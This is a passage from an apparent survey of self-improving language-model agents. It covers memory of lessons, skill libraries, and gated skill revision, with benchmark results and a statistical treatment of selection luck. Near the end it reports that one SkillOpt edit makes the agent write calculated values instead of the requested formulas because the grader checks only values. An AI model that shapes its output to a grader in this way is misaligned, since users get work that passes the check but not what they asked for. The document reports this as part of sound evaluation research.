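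The judge's category of lucky successes matters because WebArena sometimes accepts an attempt even though the agent did not work out the answer. Of 7,937 accepted attempts, the judge flagged 412 as lucky, and 345 of those contained no answer. Such attempts can lead to harmful lessons, as happened in an earlier version of Hippo. In one task, the agent had to find a user's projects with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". Hippo saved a lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks where such projects did exist, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts. Song and colleagues then excluded lucky successes and stopped showing the correct answer to the model that writes the lessons. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. In the current version, replacing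 the judge with plain success and failure labels lowers the success rate by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

Song and colleagues also compared several ways of building and updating the memory on WebArena, all with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How the agent builds and updates its memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarise each attempt separately, append only | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, append only | 70.1% |
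| Compare attempts, rewrite old entries freely | 54.6% |
| Compare attempts, add and delete (full Hippo) | 72.9% |

Comparing attempts before writing anything down provides most of the benefit, adding 8.8 points, and deletion adds another 2.8. When the model could freely reword, merge or drop old entries at each update, the agent scored almost ten points below the one without memory. A likely reason is that each rewording gives the model another chance to lose a condition or a detail, though Song and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

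The comparison also seems to need attempts that differ. Success rose by an average of 23.0 points on tasks where the agent had a lesson from mostly successful attempts, 13.0 points where the lesson came from mostly failed attempts, and only 3.3 points where it came from a task the agent had failed all eight times. Some of this gap may exist because tasks similar to one the agent has failed eight times tend to be just as hard.

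WebArena favors Hippo in two ways. Tasks from the same template often follow one another, so the agent may first use a lesson on a task nearly identical to the one it came from. The judge also sees the correct answer, and its diagnoses can pass details of that answer into the lessons. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, is a stricter test because the judge sees neither the reference solution nor the official result. Hippo still raised GPT-5.6's success rate there from 81.5% to 88.5%.

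Making eight attempts at each task is expensive. Song and colleagues put the cost on WebArena at $2.17 per task with memory and $1.93 without, a 12% difference. Both figures cover all eight attempts, so a single attempt without memory would cost about 24 cents. Retrying also helps by itself. On four of the five websites, GPT-5.6 without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight. To benefit from this, a user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt. Song and colleagues conclude that any self-evolving method should beat plain retries with the same feedback, but many published gains have not been checked against that baseline.

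### When a growing memory starts to hurt

Deletion matters more as the memory grows. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a sequence of 450 programming tasks and stopped at intervals to test it on the first 50 and on a fixed set of 50 it had never seen. They gave the same tasks in the same order to two systems that only add entries, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (which stores reusable workflows). Both helped at first, but later the agent did worse with either system than without memory. This happened sooner on the unseen tasks than on the old ones.

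After 400 tasks, Hippo held 83 lessons, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 and ReasoningBank held 665. Hippo's agent solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, compared with 62% and 60% for the better of the other two methods.

Song and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves. In their tests, ReasoningBank raised GPT-5.6's success rate on WebArena's shopping tasks by 0.9 points, whereas the ReasoningBank paper reported a gain of more than ten points with an older model. Hippo added almost eleven points on the same tasks, which suggests that ReasoningBank's small gain was not just because a stronger model has less to learn. The settings may have unintentionally favoured Hippo.

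A comparison within Hippo avoids this problem. Song and colleagues ran a version that compares attempts but never deletes lessons. After 400 tasks, it solved 72% of the early tasks and 66% of the unseen ones, 14 and 16 points below the full system. Those gaps are far larger than the 2.8 points that deletion added on WebArena. But each set has only 50 tasks, so the gaps amount to seven and eight tasks, and they come from one model and one ordering. Their exact size therefore means little, though it is plausible that deletion helps.

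Song and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline, which they did not test separately. New entries may push useful old ones out of the search results, so the old ones never reach the prompt. Or the memory may contain wrong or overly broad lessons, which do damage each time the agent retrieves them. Better search would fix the first problem, but it would make the second worse if it found the bad lessons more reliably.

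### Whether agents use what they retrieve

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a lesson in the prompt affects what the agent does. They tampered with the memory of four systems (ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank, and G-Memory, in which several agents share a memory) and ran them in nine environments, including household chores, websites, mathematics and Wikipedia questions.

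Some of these systems give the agent both raw experience (records of past attempts) and condensed lessons. Zhao and colleagues emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of the words, or replaced them with irrelevant remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." In the most extreme version, they replaced the lessons with dots and dollar signs.

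Tampering with the raw records usually reduced performance greatly, but tampering with the lessons often made little difference. On ALFWorld, G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of the chores. This fell to 47.8% with irrelevant records, but only to 77.6%, or one chore fewer, with filler in place of the lessons. The pattern held for larger and newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

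ReasoningBank gives the agent only lessons, with no raw records to overshadow them. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, the agent's success rate fell on all four WebArena sites they tested. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or filler mostly didn't lower the success rate, and sometimes raised it slightly. Part of the benefit seems to have come from having a block of text labelled as experience in the prompt, regardless of its content.

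This result gives reason to doubt that an agent's improvement comes from the content of its notes, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that the agent ignored a lesson. If a lesson makes an agent succeed at six tasks and fail at six others, the average stays the same even though the lesson changed twelve outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that an agent failed because of a lesson. In one, a customer wanted to know the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent recalled a lesson not to open an order's details when the total was already visible, so it read a figure off the list and reported $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened the details and found the right amount, $365.42.

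The averages are also noisy, because many of the test sets have only about a hundred tasks, and a true effect of five points is hard to tell from chance at that size. One of the interventions, corrupting the lessons, is also fairly mild. In the published example, error codes replace a few words but the advice is still readable, so an agent could follow it and do just as well. The filler is a better test of whether content matters. The large effect of the raw records isn't all due to what the agent learned from them. A past attempt also shows the agent the format for writing its actions, and a record with its steps in the wrong order may confuse it.

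Yin and colleagues' tests of single decisions suggest that lessons can matter a great deal, but that most don't. Song and colleagues give an example where a lesson's content directly affects the answer. On a question about spending on home decoration, the agent answered $260.69 in all eight attempts without memory. With a lesson about including each item's share of the shipping, it answered $265.69, the correct amount, in all eight attempts. Filler text couldn't have produced the extra five dollars. The example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often lessons work this well.

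Zhao and colleagues give three explanations for their result, one of which is that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. They examined WebArena tasks that the agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In some of these failures, including 79% of those for Qwen3-32B on the shopping site, the lesson distracted the agent from its goal. In others, the agent trusted an outdated assumption about the page or drew a conclusion without checking it. This explanation accounts better for how lessons do harm than for why agents ignore them.

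They also suspect a bias inside the models. They estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output and found that lessons had little influence at any layer of the network, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. However, they measured this just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had sent the agent to the right page ten steps earlier, its effect would by then be part of the record of the current attempt, and the method would not attribute it to the lesson.

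The third explanation is that some tasks require little beyond what the model learned in training. On two sets of multi-step Wikipedia questions, tampering with either kind of experience changed ExpeL's score by at most five points, upward on one set and downward on the other. Such questions are a poor test of whether agents use their lessons, since even a perfect lesson would add little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents retrieve experience only when a task needs it, instead of placing it at the top of every prompt.

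## Building a library of reusable skills

A lesson leaves the model to work out each action, and the model can make a mistake at any step. To follow "Split breakfast from lodging", the expense agent has to find the price of breakfast, subtract it from the total and type in both amounts, and it may type €81 instead of €18. A skill stores the procedure itself, for example as a script the agent can call to read the receipt, do the subtraction and fill in both lines without typing errors. But the script is more brittle. If finance renames a field on the form, the script may stop working, while a model following the lesson would probably find the new field.

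Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, divide a skill into three parts, $(M, R, C)$: instructions ($M$), any supporting material, such as scripts or templates ($R$), and the conditions under which the agent should use the skill ($C$). But Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers and found that they use "skill" for at least six kinds of thing, including short written lessons and abilities trained into a model's weights.

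### Functions, workflows and folders

The simplest skill to reuse is a code function, which runs by itself once the agent calls it with a few inputs. A workflow is a written list of steps that the agent reads and carries out. A skill can also be a folder that holds both instructions and code.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a common format for such folders. Each folder has a SKILL.md file with the instructions, and may also include scripts and reference documents. The example in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* covers a company's branding, and includes a document about slide decks and a Python script that applies a template. At the start of a task, the harness puts only the name and description of each skill in the prompt. The agent opens the rest if the skill looks relevant, so a long skill takes up little space in the prompt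 until the agent needs it.

Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Cursor, GitHub and VS Code were among its adopters, and OpenAI added it to its coding agent, Codex, two days after the standard came out (Willison, 2025). By spring 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, had counted about two million skills in public repositories, marketplaces and partner collections, though some skills may appear in more than one of these. Of the 767,000 they downloaded, 60% consisted only of a SKILL.md file, so most skills in circulation are written instructions without any code.

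### Voyager: skills from practice

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built one of the first skill libraries for a language-model agent. Their agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. The weights of the model, GPT-4, never change. The agent improves by adding JavaScript functions to a library:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt lists the agent's possessions and surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed, and asks for something new that isn't too hard yet.
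2. The harness retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library, and GPT-4 writes a function for the task with those skills in its prompt.
3. The harness runs the function in the game and collects error messages from the code interpreter and messages from the game, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 acts as a critic. It compares the agent's state with the task, decides whether the agent has succeeded, and if not, suggests what to do differently.
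5. GPT-4 repairs the function, and the harness runs it again. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task and may come back to this one later.
6. Once the critic accepts the result, the function enters the library. GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and the harness stores the function under the embedding of that description.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a function to craft an "acacia axe". The interpreter returned an error because the game has no such item, and GPT-4 changed the function to craft a wooden axe out of acacia planks.

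This loop avoids one of the problems with lessons, which is that a model writes them after the episode is over and stores them untested. Voyager stores the same program that completed the task. If the critic was right, that program has worked at least once, though it may still fail in other circumstances.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It also made its first wooden tool about fifteen times faster than AutoGPT, the best of those agents. Very little of that speed came from the library, since Voyager needed 6 rounds with it and 7 without it, while AutoGPT needed 92. The library mattered more for harder tools. Voyager took 21 rounds to make iron tools with the library and 29 without it. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and never made one without it.

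Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. It took an average of 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. Without the library, it also failed one of its three attempts at a diamond pickaxe. AutoGPT failed all four tasks by itself, but with Voyager's library it solved three of them at least once. Each average comes from three runs. The new world had the same crafting recipes as the old one, so a function that smelts iron in one also works in the other.

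Removing the critic cut the number of items found by 73%, a larger drop than removing any other source of feedback caused. Without it, the agent has no good way to tell when to store a function and move on. The critic still made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider.

### Skills for websites

A function written to navigate one shopping site will usually fail on another, so the two best-known systems for learning web skills build a separate library for each site.

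*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores reusable routines called workflows. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model looks for parts of the trajectory that are likely to recur, such as searching for a product, and writes each one as a goal followed by steps. Each step describes the page, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The workflows then go into the agent's prompt.

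GPT-4 completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks with this method. The best earlier agent without human-written help for these sites completed 23.5%, but it used a fuller version of each page. When Wang, Mao and colleagues gave it the same view as their own agent, it completed 15.0%, so the gain in the fairer comparison is 20.5 points. Some of this gain comes from tasks that are near-repeats built from the same template. On a subset of about 200 tasks with one task per template, the scores were 33.2% and 20.5%, a gain of 12.7 points. The agent also had fewer tasks to learn from in this test, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

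*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) follows Voyager more closely. Its agent explores a website before any user gives it a task. GPT-4o looks at a page and proposes a short task to practise, such as identifying a pill on Drugs.com by its markings and colour. The agent tries the task, and a model uses screenshots and other records to judge whether it succeeded. If so, GPT-4o turns the trajectory into a Python function. The harness then checks the code for common errors and runs it. If the function needs test inputs, a model generates them.

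Each function also has notes about its earlier runs. According to its notes, the pill function once failed because several buttons on the page matched "Search". The function now uses a more specific description of the button.

The agent spent 160 rounds practising and testing on each site. On WebArena, the library raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o mini went from 9.2% to 14.1% using functions that GPT-4o wrote, so a weak model can benefit from a stronger model's practice. On four live websites, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, about nine more tasks out of 57. The agent practised only on tasks it proposed itself, so these gains didn't come just from storing answers to the test.

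The skills took a lot of computation to learn, though, and an agent could use that computation on the test tasks instead. Zheng and colleagues list AutoEval, which builds no library and uses a model's judgement to guide further attempts at each task, at 26.9% on WebArena. That is only three points below SkillWeaver, but the two methods run on different agents, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better use of computation.

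### Building skills from other skills

Once a library contains a few simple skills, the agent can combine them into larger ones. Voyager's functions can call each other, and Voyager prompts GPT-4 to keep them general for this reason. In SkillWeaver, a function that applies several filters to search results calls another function to close a pop-up and two more to narrow the search. Workflows can also build on earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by name, then used those steps in a longer workflow for finding a place's zip code.

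Composition saves work, but it also lets an error in one skill spread to everything that depends on it. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, for example, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1 use expert-written skills to build an investment portfolio in nine stages, following a client's rules about risk. The final portfolio obeyed the rules in all 33 runs when each stage received correct inputs, but broke them in all 33 when each stage received the agent's own output from earlier stages.

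In the first stage, the agent rewrote the client's rules in a slightly different format, so the code in a later stage couldn't find some of the limits, including those on single stocks and sectors. It dropped them without raising an error. The compliance check used the same incomplete list and found nothing wrong. Only a final comparison with the client's original rules revealed the missing limits.

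The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are, because it involved one model with one client, and the software that chose the portfolio couldn't represent some of the limits in any case. But a skill library can fail in the same way. If a new skill calls a faulty old one, a test that also relies on the old skill may well pass.

### Choosing a skill

An agent with a thousand skills can't read them all before each task. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval, which narrows the library to a few candidates, from routing, which chooses which of them to run at each step.

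To retrieve skills, Voyager first has GPT-3.5 write a rough suggestion for how to do the task, then searches the library with that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. This helps because a skill for smelting iron has little in common with the words "make a compass" but closely matches a plan that begins with smelting iron. SkillWeaver has a model pick out the relevant functions and also removes any whose starting conditions the current page doesn't meet. That makes it easier to rule out skills that only sound relevant, such as a function for sorting search results when the agent is still on the login page.

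Agent Workflow Memory mostly avoids the problem by keeping a small collection of workflows for each site, but this works only while the collection stays small. In Song and colleagues' long test, the agent eventually did worse with Agent Workflow Memory than with no memory. Li's survey also reports that searching one undivided list can become less reliable as a library grows.

Even a good function doesn't help if the agent overlooks it or gives it the wrong input. On a recipe site, SkillWeaver's agent had a function that could search for hamburgers but didn't choose it when asked to save a hamburger recipe. When asked to find chocolate chip cookies without nuts, the agent chose a suitable function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned no results.

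### Skills written by people and skills written by models

A model can also write skills from what it already knows, which takes less time than learning them through practice. SkillsBench measures how well this works. Its tasks come from professional work, such as analysing flood records or financial filings, and automatic tests grade the results.

The latest version has 87 tasks and 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gains were largest on tasks that needed a specific piece of expertise. For one task on flood risk, the skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the code functions for fitting it, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

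The average gain is probably higher than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and took their skills from the top quarter by quality. Even these skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some of those tasks, the skill led the agent to use a heavier method than necessary, or to pass over a simpler one that would have worked. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, while tasks with fewer gained 18 or 19. The extra skills may have reduced the gain, or those tasks may have differed in other ways.

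Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills in three configurations. In one session, an agent received the task and a guide to writing skills. It could look around the task's files, but its instructions were to write skills for this type of task and not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The pass rates were:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
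|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents with self-generated skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks and seven configurations. Curated skills added 16.2 points there, about the same as in the latest version, but self-generated skills, tested in five of the configurations, lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. In the first version, an agent wrote down the relevant procedures and then solved the task itself. The models, the tasks and the way skills are generated have all changed since then, so the larger loss doesn't mean that newer models write worse skills.

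Much of the drop in the Codex and Gemini CLI configurations remains unexplained. In ten of the twelve trajectories that Li and colleagues read from these configurations, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice can't have caused those failures. A few runs are missing from the results, but even if they all counted as failures, they would account for only one to three points of the drop.

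In Claude Code, both agents worked in the same environment within a single trial, and writing skills sometimes interfered with the task. In one trial, the agent assigned to write a skill produced a correct solution and checked it. Because it had been told not to solve the task, it saved the solution only in a temporary folder, and the trial ended before the second agent produced anything.

Some skills affected the results, but not always as intended. A skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object included the claim that the scan was in millimetres. The second agent relied on this and gave an answer that was off by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, so the task may have been ambiguous. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact parts of an app that needed fixing. It worked as an answer key for that task and would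 be of little use for any other.

In the SkillsBench experiment, the agent wrote each skill before anyone had attempted the task. The update rule had no attempt or feedback to learn from, so the experiment did not test learning from experience. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between skills that a system derives from past runs and skills that it writes on demand from a task's requirements. SkillsBench tests the second kind, which depends mainly on what the model already knows. Voyager and SkillWeaver produce the first kind, so the SkillsBench result gives little reason to doubt them. Ding and colleagues describe a system whose skills, after revision based on feedback, outperformed curated ones.

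### Why tested code matters

A curated skill may help because of its instructions or because of its code. Bek and colleagues tested the two separately. They gave agents twelve kinds of investment task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Their main analysis covers eight models:

| What the agent could use | Average score |
|---|---|
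| No skills | 0.366 |
| Self-generated skills | 0.371 |
| Curated documents only | 0.422 |
| Expert-written tools only | 0.561 |
| Full curated skills, with documents and code | 0.528 |

Full curated skills added 0.162. Self-generated skills added 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero, and doubled the number of tokens the agent used.

Most of the benefit came from code, and Bek and colleagues explain why with an example. To choose among 30 stocks, an agent needs a covariance matrix, a table of 900 numbers that describes how the stocks' returns move together. If the model copies this table into a call to an optimiser, some of the last digits come out wrong. In the simplest version of the problem, the best portfolio weights $w$ are proportional to

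$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\mu$ is the list of expected returns. Inverting $\Sigma$ can greatly magnify small errors, so a few wrong digits can lead to a different portfolio. The curated skills avoid this because their scripts take the numbers straight from the task's data, and the model never has to copy them. An agent could have a perfect description of the method and still get the wrong answer by retyping the table.

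Adding documents to the tools slightly lowered the average score. One likely reason is that each agent had only twelve turns, and reading the documents used some of them. The agents with full skills also had to run the code through an extra layer, so the two conditions weren't identical.

Documents helped most on the task of naming the types of risk in a portfolio. Agents scored 0.382 on this task with documents alone and 0.029 with tools alone. But the documents listed the four exact labels that the scoring program accepted, and an agent that described a risk correctly in other words got no credit. After Bek and colleagues later corrected this and two other scoring problems, the benefit of full curated skills on this task across six models fell from 0.376 to 0.079, while their average benefit over all twelve tasks fell only from 0.218 to 0.192.

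Self-generated skills came without tested code, so the fairest comparison is with curated documents alone, which scored 0.051 higher. Part of that gap arose because agents spent turns writing the skills. In a smaller follow-up with four models, Bek and colleagues removed a length limit that had cut some documents short. Self-generated skills then scored 0.039 higher than no skills, a small but clear gain, but comparable documents written by people still scored 0.066 higher than the self-generated ones. In all of these tests, the agent wrote and used its skills within a single episode. Bek and colleagues suggest that such skills may help more if agents keep, test and correct them over many episodes, but they did not test this.

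## Revising a skill and deciding whether to keep the change

An agent that keeps its skills can correct them as their faults come to light. Suppose the expense agent has a written skill for filing hotel bills, and finance rejects several reports because the agent left out the city tax. A model could add a line about city tax to the skill. The line might fix those reports, but it might also lead the agent to invent a tax in cities that don't charge one. Methods for revising skills therefore usually test a change before keeping it, in a loop like this:

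1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current skill.
2. A model reads the trajectories and the feedback and diagnoses the failures.
3. The model proposes edits, which give one or more candidate skills.
4. The agent attempts a set of tasks with each candidate, and the harness scores the results.
5. If a candidate passes a fixed test, called a gate, it replaces the current skill. Otherwise the old skill stays.

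Careful methods use separate validation tasks in step 4. With $\hat{a}(s)$ for the measured pass rate of skill $s$ on the validation tasks, and $s'$ for the candidate, the simplest gate is

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } \hat{a}(s') > \hat{a}(s_t) \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A third set, the held-out test tasks, serves only to measure the final skill.

### SkillOpt: small edits and a strict gate

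*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a skill file much as engineers train the weights of a neural network. One model, the agent, attempts tasks, and a second, the optimizer, edits the skill. In each round, the agent typically attempts 40 training tasks. The optimizer reads the failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and looks for patterns that recur within a group. It then merges and ranks its proposed edits and by default applies at most four, a limit that falls to two during training. Each edit adds, replaces or deletes a passage, so most of the skill keeps its wording.

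The harness scores the edited skill on the validation tasks and accepts it only if it scores strictly higher than the current skill. After a rejection, the harness records the edits and the drop in score. The optimizer has access to this record until the end of the current pass through the training tasks, so it can avoid proposing the same edits again. Between passes, the optimizer compares how the same 20 tasks went under the old and new skills. It then writes longer-term guidance into a protected section of the file, and this guidance must pass the same validation test.

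SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%, compared with 73.7% for skills written by people. The benchmarks cover web questions, spreadsheets, office documents, scanned pages, mathematics and ALFWorld's household chores. Across seven models and three harnesses, SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all 52 comparisons.

The final skills were short, between 379 and 1,995 tokens, and each contained one to four accepted edits. The office-document skill contained only one. The number of tokens used per point gained ranged from about 0.6 million on spreadsheets to 46 million on scanned pages.

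Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the record of rejected edits, scores fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks. Without the longer-term guidance and the optimizer's notes on which edits tend to work, the spreadsheet score fell from 77.5% to 55.0%, but the other two scores fell by less than two points. None of these experiments removed the gate, so they don't show how much it contributes.

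### GEPA: keeping candidates with different strengths

SkillOpt always edits the current skill, so it can get stuck if its first good idea can't be improved much further. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of candidates instead. It uses the same loop as SkillOpt but revises an AI system's prompts rather than skill files. A model reads a few trajectories, along with text feedback such as compiler errors, and may rewrite a whole prompt because GEPA doesn't limit the size of an edit. If the new version does better than the old one on the same small batch of training tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on all the validation tasks.

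To choose which candidate to revise next, GEPA finds the top score on each validation task and keeps the candidates that hold at least one of these scores. It discards any that another candidate matches or beats on every task, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Suppose one version of the expense agent's prompt handles hotel bills perfectly but fails on taxi receipts, and a second does the reverse. A third might have a better average than either without being the best on any task. GEPA would revise one of the first two, because each does better than the third on one kind of expense. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

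On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, revising only the best candidate raised the average test score from 48.8% to 54.9%, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Across six benchmarks, GRPO raised the average score from 45.2% to 48.9%, and GEPA raised it to 54.9%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO did better on one benchmark, made up of competition mathematics problems, where it scored 38% against GEPA's 32%. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidates on validation tasks and decide which to keep, rather than to find new ones.

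### How selection rewards luck

A validation score is a measurement, and it contains some luck. Picking the highest of several scores tends to pick the luckiest one. Suppose the current skill has a true pass rate of 60%, and a model proposes four candidates that are exactly as good. The harness scores each on 20 tasks, and the results are independent. A single score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

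or 11 percentage points. The highest of four such scores lies on average about 1.03 standard errors above the true rate, so the best candidate should score about 71%. It looks like an improvement of 11 points, but nothing has improved.

The error grows with more candidates and with fewer tasks. This table gives the expected score of the best candidate when the true pass rate of every candidate is 60%:

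| Candidates | 10 tasks each | 20 tasks each | 80 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 10 | 83% | 76% | 68% |
| 20 | 87% | 80% | 70% |

Halving the error in a skill's measured score takes about four times as many tasks. A strict gate like SkillOpt's doesn't remove this error. If the harness scores the current skill and four equally good candidates on 20 tasks each, at least one candidate will beat the current skill about 74% of the time.

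A fresh test set corrects the bias. If the winner attempts 20 new tasks, its expected score is 60% again, because those tasks had no part in choosing it. The new score still has a standard error of 11 points, so on a test set this small it can be well above or below 60%. If the developers dislike the result and go back to try the runner-up, they are selecting on the test set, and it is no longer fresh.

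Luck can also block real improvements. Suppose a candidate is accepted with a lucky score of 14 out of 20. SkillOpt keeps that score instead of measuring it again, so the next candidate needs at least 15. A skill with a true pass rate of 65%, a real gain of five points, would be rejected about three times in four.

Candidates usually attempt the same validation tasks, so an easy batch helps them all equally. A candidate can still win by luck, because results vary between runs and some edits happen to suit those particular tasks. This may have happened in the GEPA experiments on IFBench, a benchmark of following instructions. A variant that combines prompts from different candidates scored 28.2% on the test tasks, while the starting prompt scored 36.9%. The starting prompt was also in the pool, so the winning prompt must have done at least as well on validation. Either it was lucky there,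 or the test tasks differ from the validation tasks in a way that matters.

Researchers can make the same error when they choose a method's settings. Yang and colleagues scored their final skills on separate test tasks, so luck at the gate doesn't directly inflate their results. They also tried different settings, such as larger edit limits. The default settings scored 87.1% on web questions, 77.5% on spreadsheets and 61.3% on mathematics. Their main results of 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9% match the highest test scores among the trials that used the same division of tasks. If they chose the settings by test score, a few points of the reported gains are probably luck. The spreadsheet gain would still be about 36 points with the default settings.

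### Rules that fit only the training tasks

A candidate can also pass the gate because it overfits the training and validation tasks. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested five revision methods, including SkillOpt and GEPA, and a skill written once without revision on six benchmarks, all with the same model and agent. For each final skill, they compared how much it improved results over no skill on the training tasks and on test tasks of the same kind.

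Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved the training score. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, thirteen kept part of it, and three kept none. Ten of the 36 did worse on the test tasks than no skill. The test sets have only 17 to 40 tasks, so one task changes a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and some of the lost gain may be due to luck in selection.

An edit can raise the training score while adding a visible mistake to the skill. In one SkillOpt run on biomedical programming tasks, an early edit added general checks, such as confirming that a table has the right number of rows. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. A later edit changed the skill so that the agent should always create a summary file, not just when the task requires one. This raised the training score by 5 points, more than the early edit did, but lowered the test score by 5.

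Piao and colleagues tested whether a model could spot such edits by reading them. A judge model read and scored each finished skill separately. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills for the same benchmark, the skill with the higher judge score also had the higher test score. The judge did much worse on 45 single edits. Its predictions correlated weakly with the real effect on spreadsheet tasks (0.39) and almost not at all on the biomedical tasks. It predicted that both of the edits above would do harm.

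Several methods make the gate or the edits stricter. Piao and colleagues' own method counts the validation tasks that an edit repairs, $R$, and those that it breaks, $B$, and keeps the edit only if

$$R - 2B > 0$$

An edit with no real effect should repair about as many tasks as it breaks, so it is far less likely to pass this gate by chance than to pass a simple comparison of scores. Their method had the best test score on all six benchmarks, but it also writes a new skill for every test task and may retry once, so the result can't be credited to the gate alone. *AtomSearch* (2026) describes a check on the edit itself. Each edit must cite failures that share a cause and at least one success it must preserve. For the city tax rule, that success could be an accepted bill from a city without the tax.

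*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate revisions per round and accepts the best one only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks no more than a set share. Lin, Liu and colleagues also tested SkillOpt on a tool-use benchmark that Yang and colleagues had not included. SkillOpt lowered the scores of two Qwen models by 16.6 and 19.4 points, while SkillBoost raised them by 3.3 and 2.3. As competitors, they may not have found SkillOpt's best settings, but the losses are too large to ignore. SkillBoost also has a weakness, because its gate scores candidates on the same tasks that prompted the edits. The best of several candidates may have scored well by luck, and only the final test scores guard against that.

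Even a fresh test set can't reveal a flaw that all the tasks share. One of SkillOpt's spreadsheet edits has the agent write calculated values in the cells, even when the user's request mentions formulas, because the grader checks only the values. This helps on every spreadsheet task in the benchmark, including the test tasks, but it would hurt a user who wants the totals to update next month.

### Skill∞ and its practice tasks

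*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) leaves more of the decision to a model. An agent follows a written procedure for improving skills. It reads trajectories, writes one or two candidate revisions at a time, and may create up to four per skill. A separate model session reviews each candidate and rejects those that make no substantive change, that the agent never opens, or that are unusable as written. The first agent then chooses among the rest by weighing their validation scores against the evidence in the trajectories.

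The written procedure is itself a skill, and the agent can revise it. Under the original version, the agent was to accept a candidate that tied with the current skill if the change addressed a diagnosed failure. The revised version also requires evidence of progress on that failure. The share of tied candidates that the agent selected fell from 83% to 54%, whereas SkillOpt would have rejected all of them.

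Tao and colleagues tested the skills on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, the benchmark of professional work from the previous section, with GPT-6 Luna as the model:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
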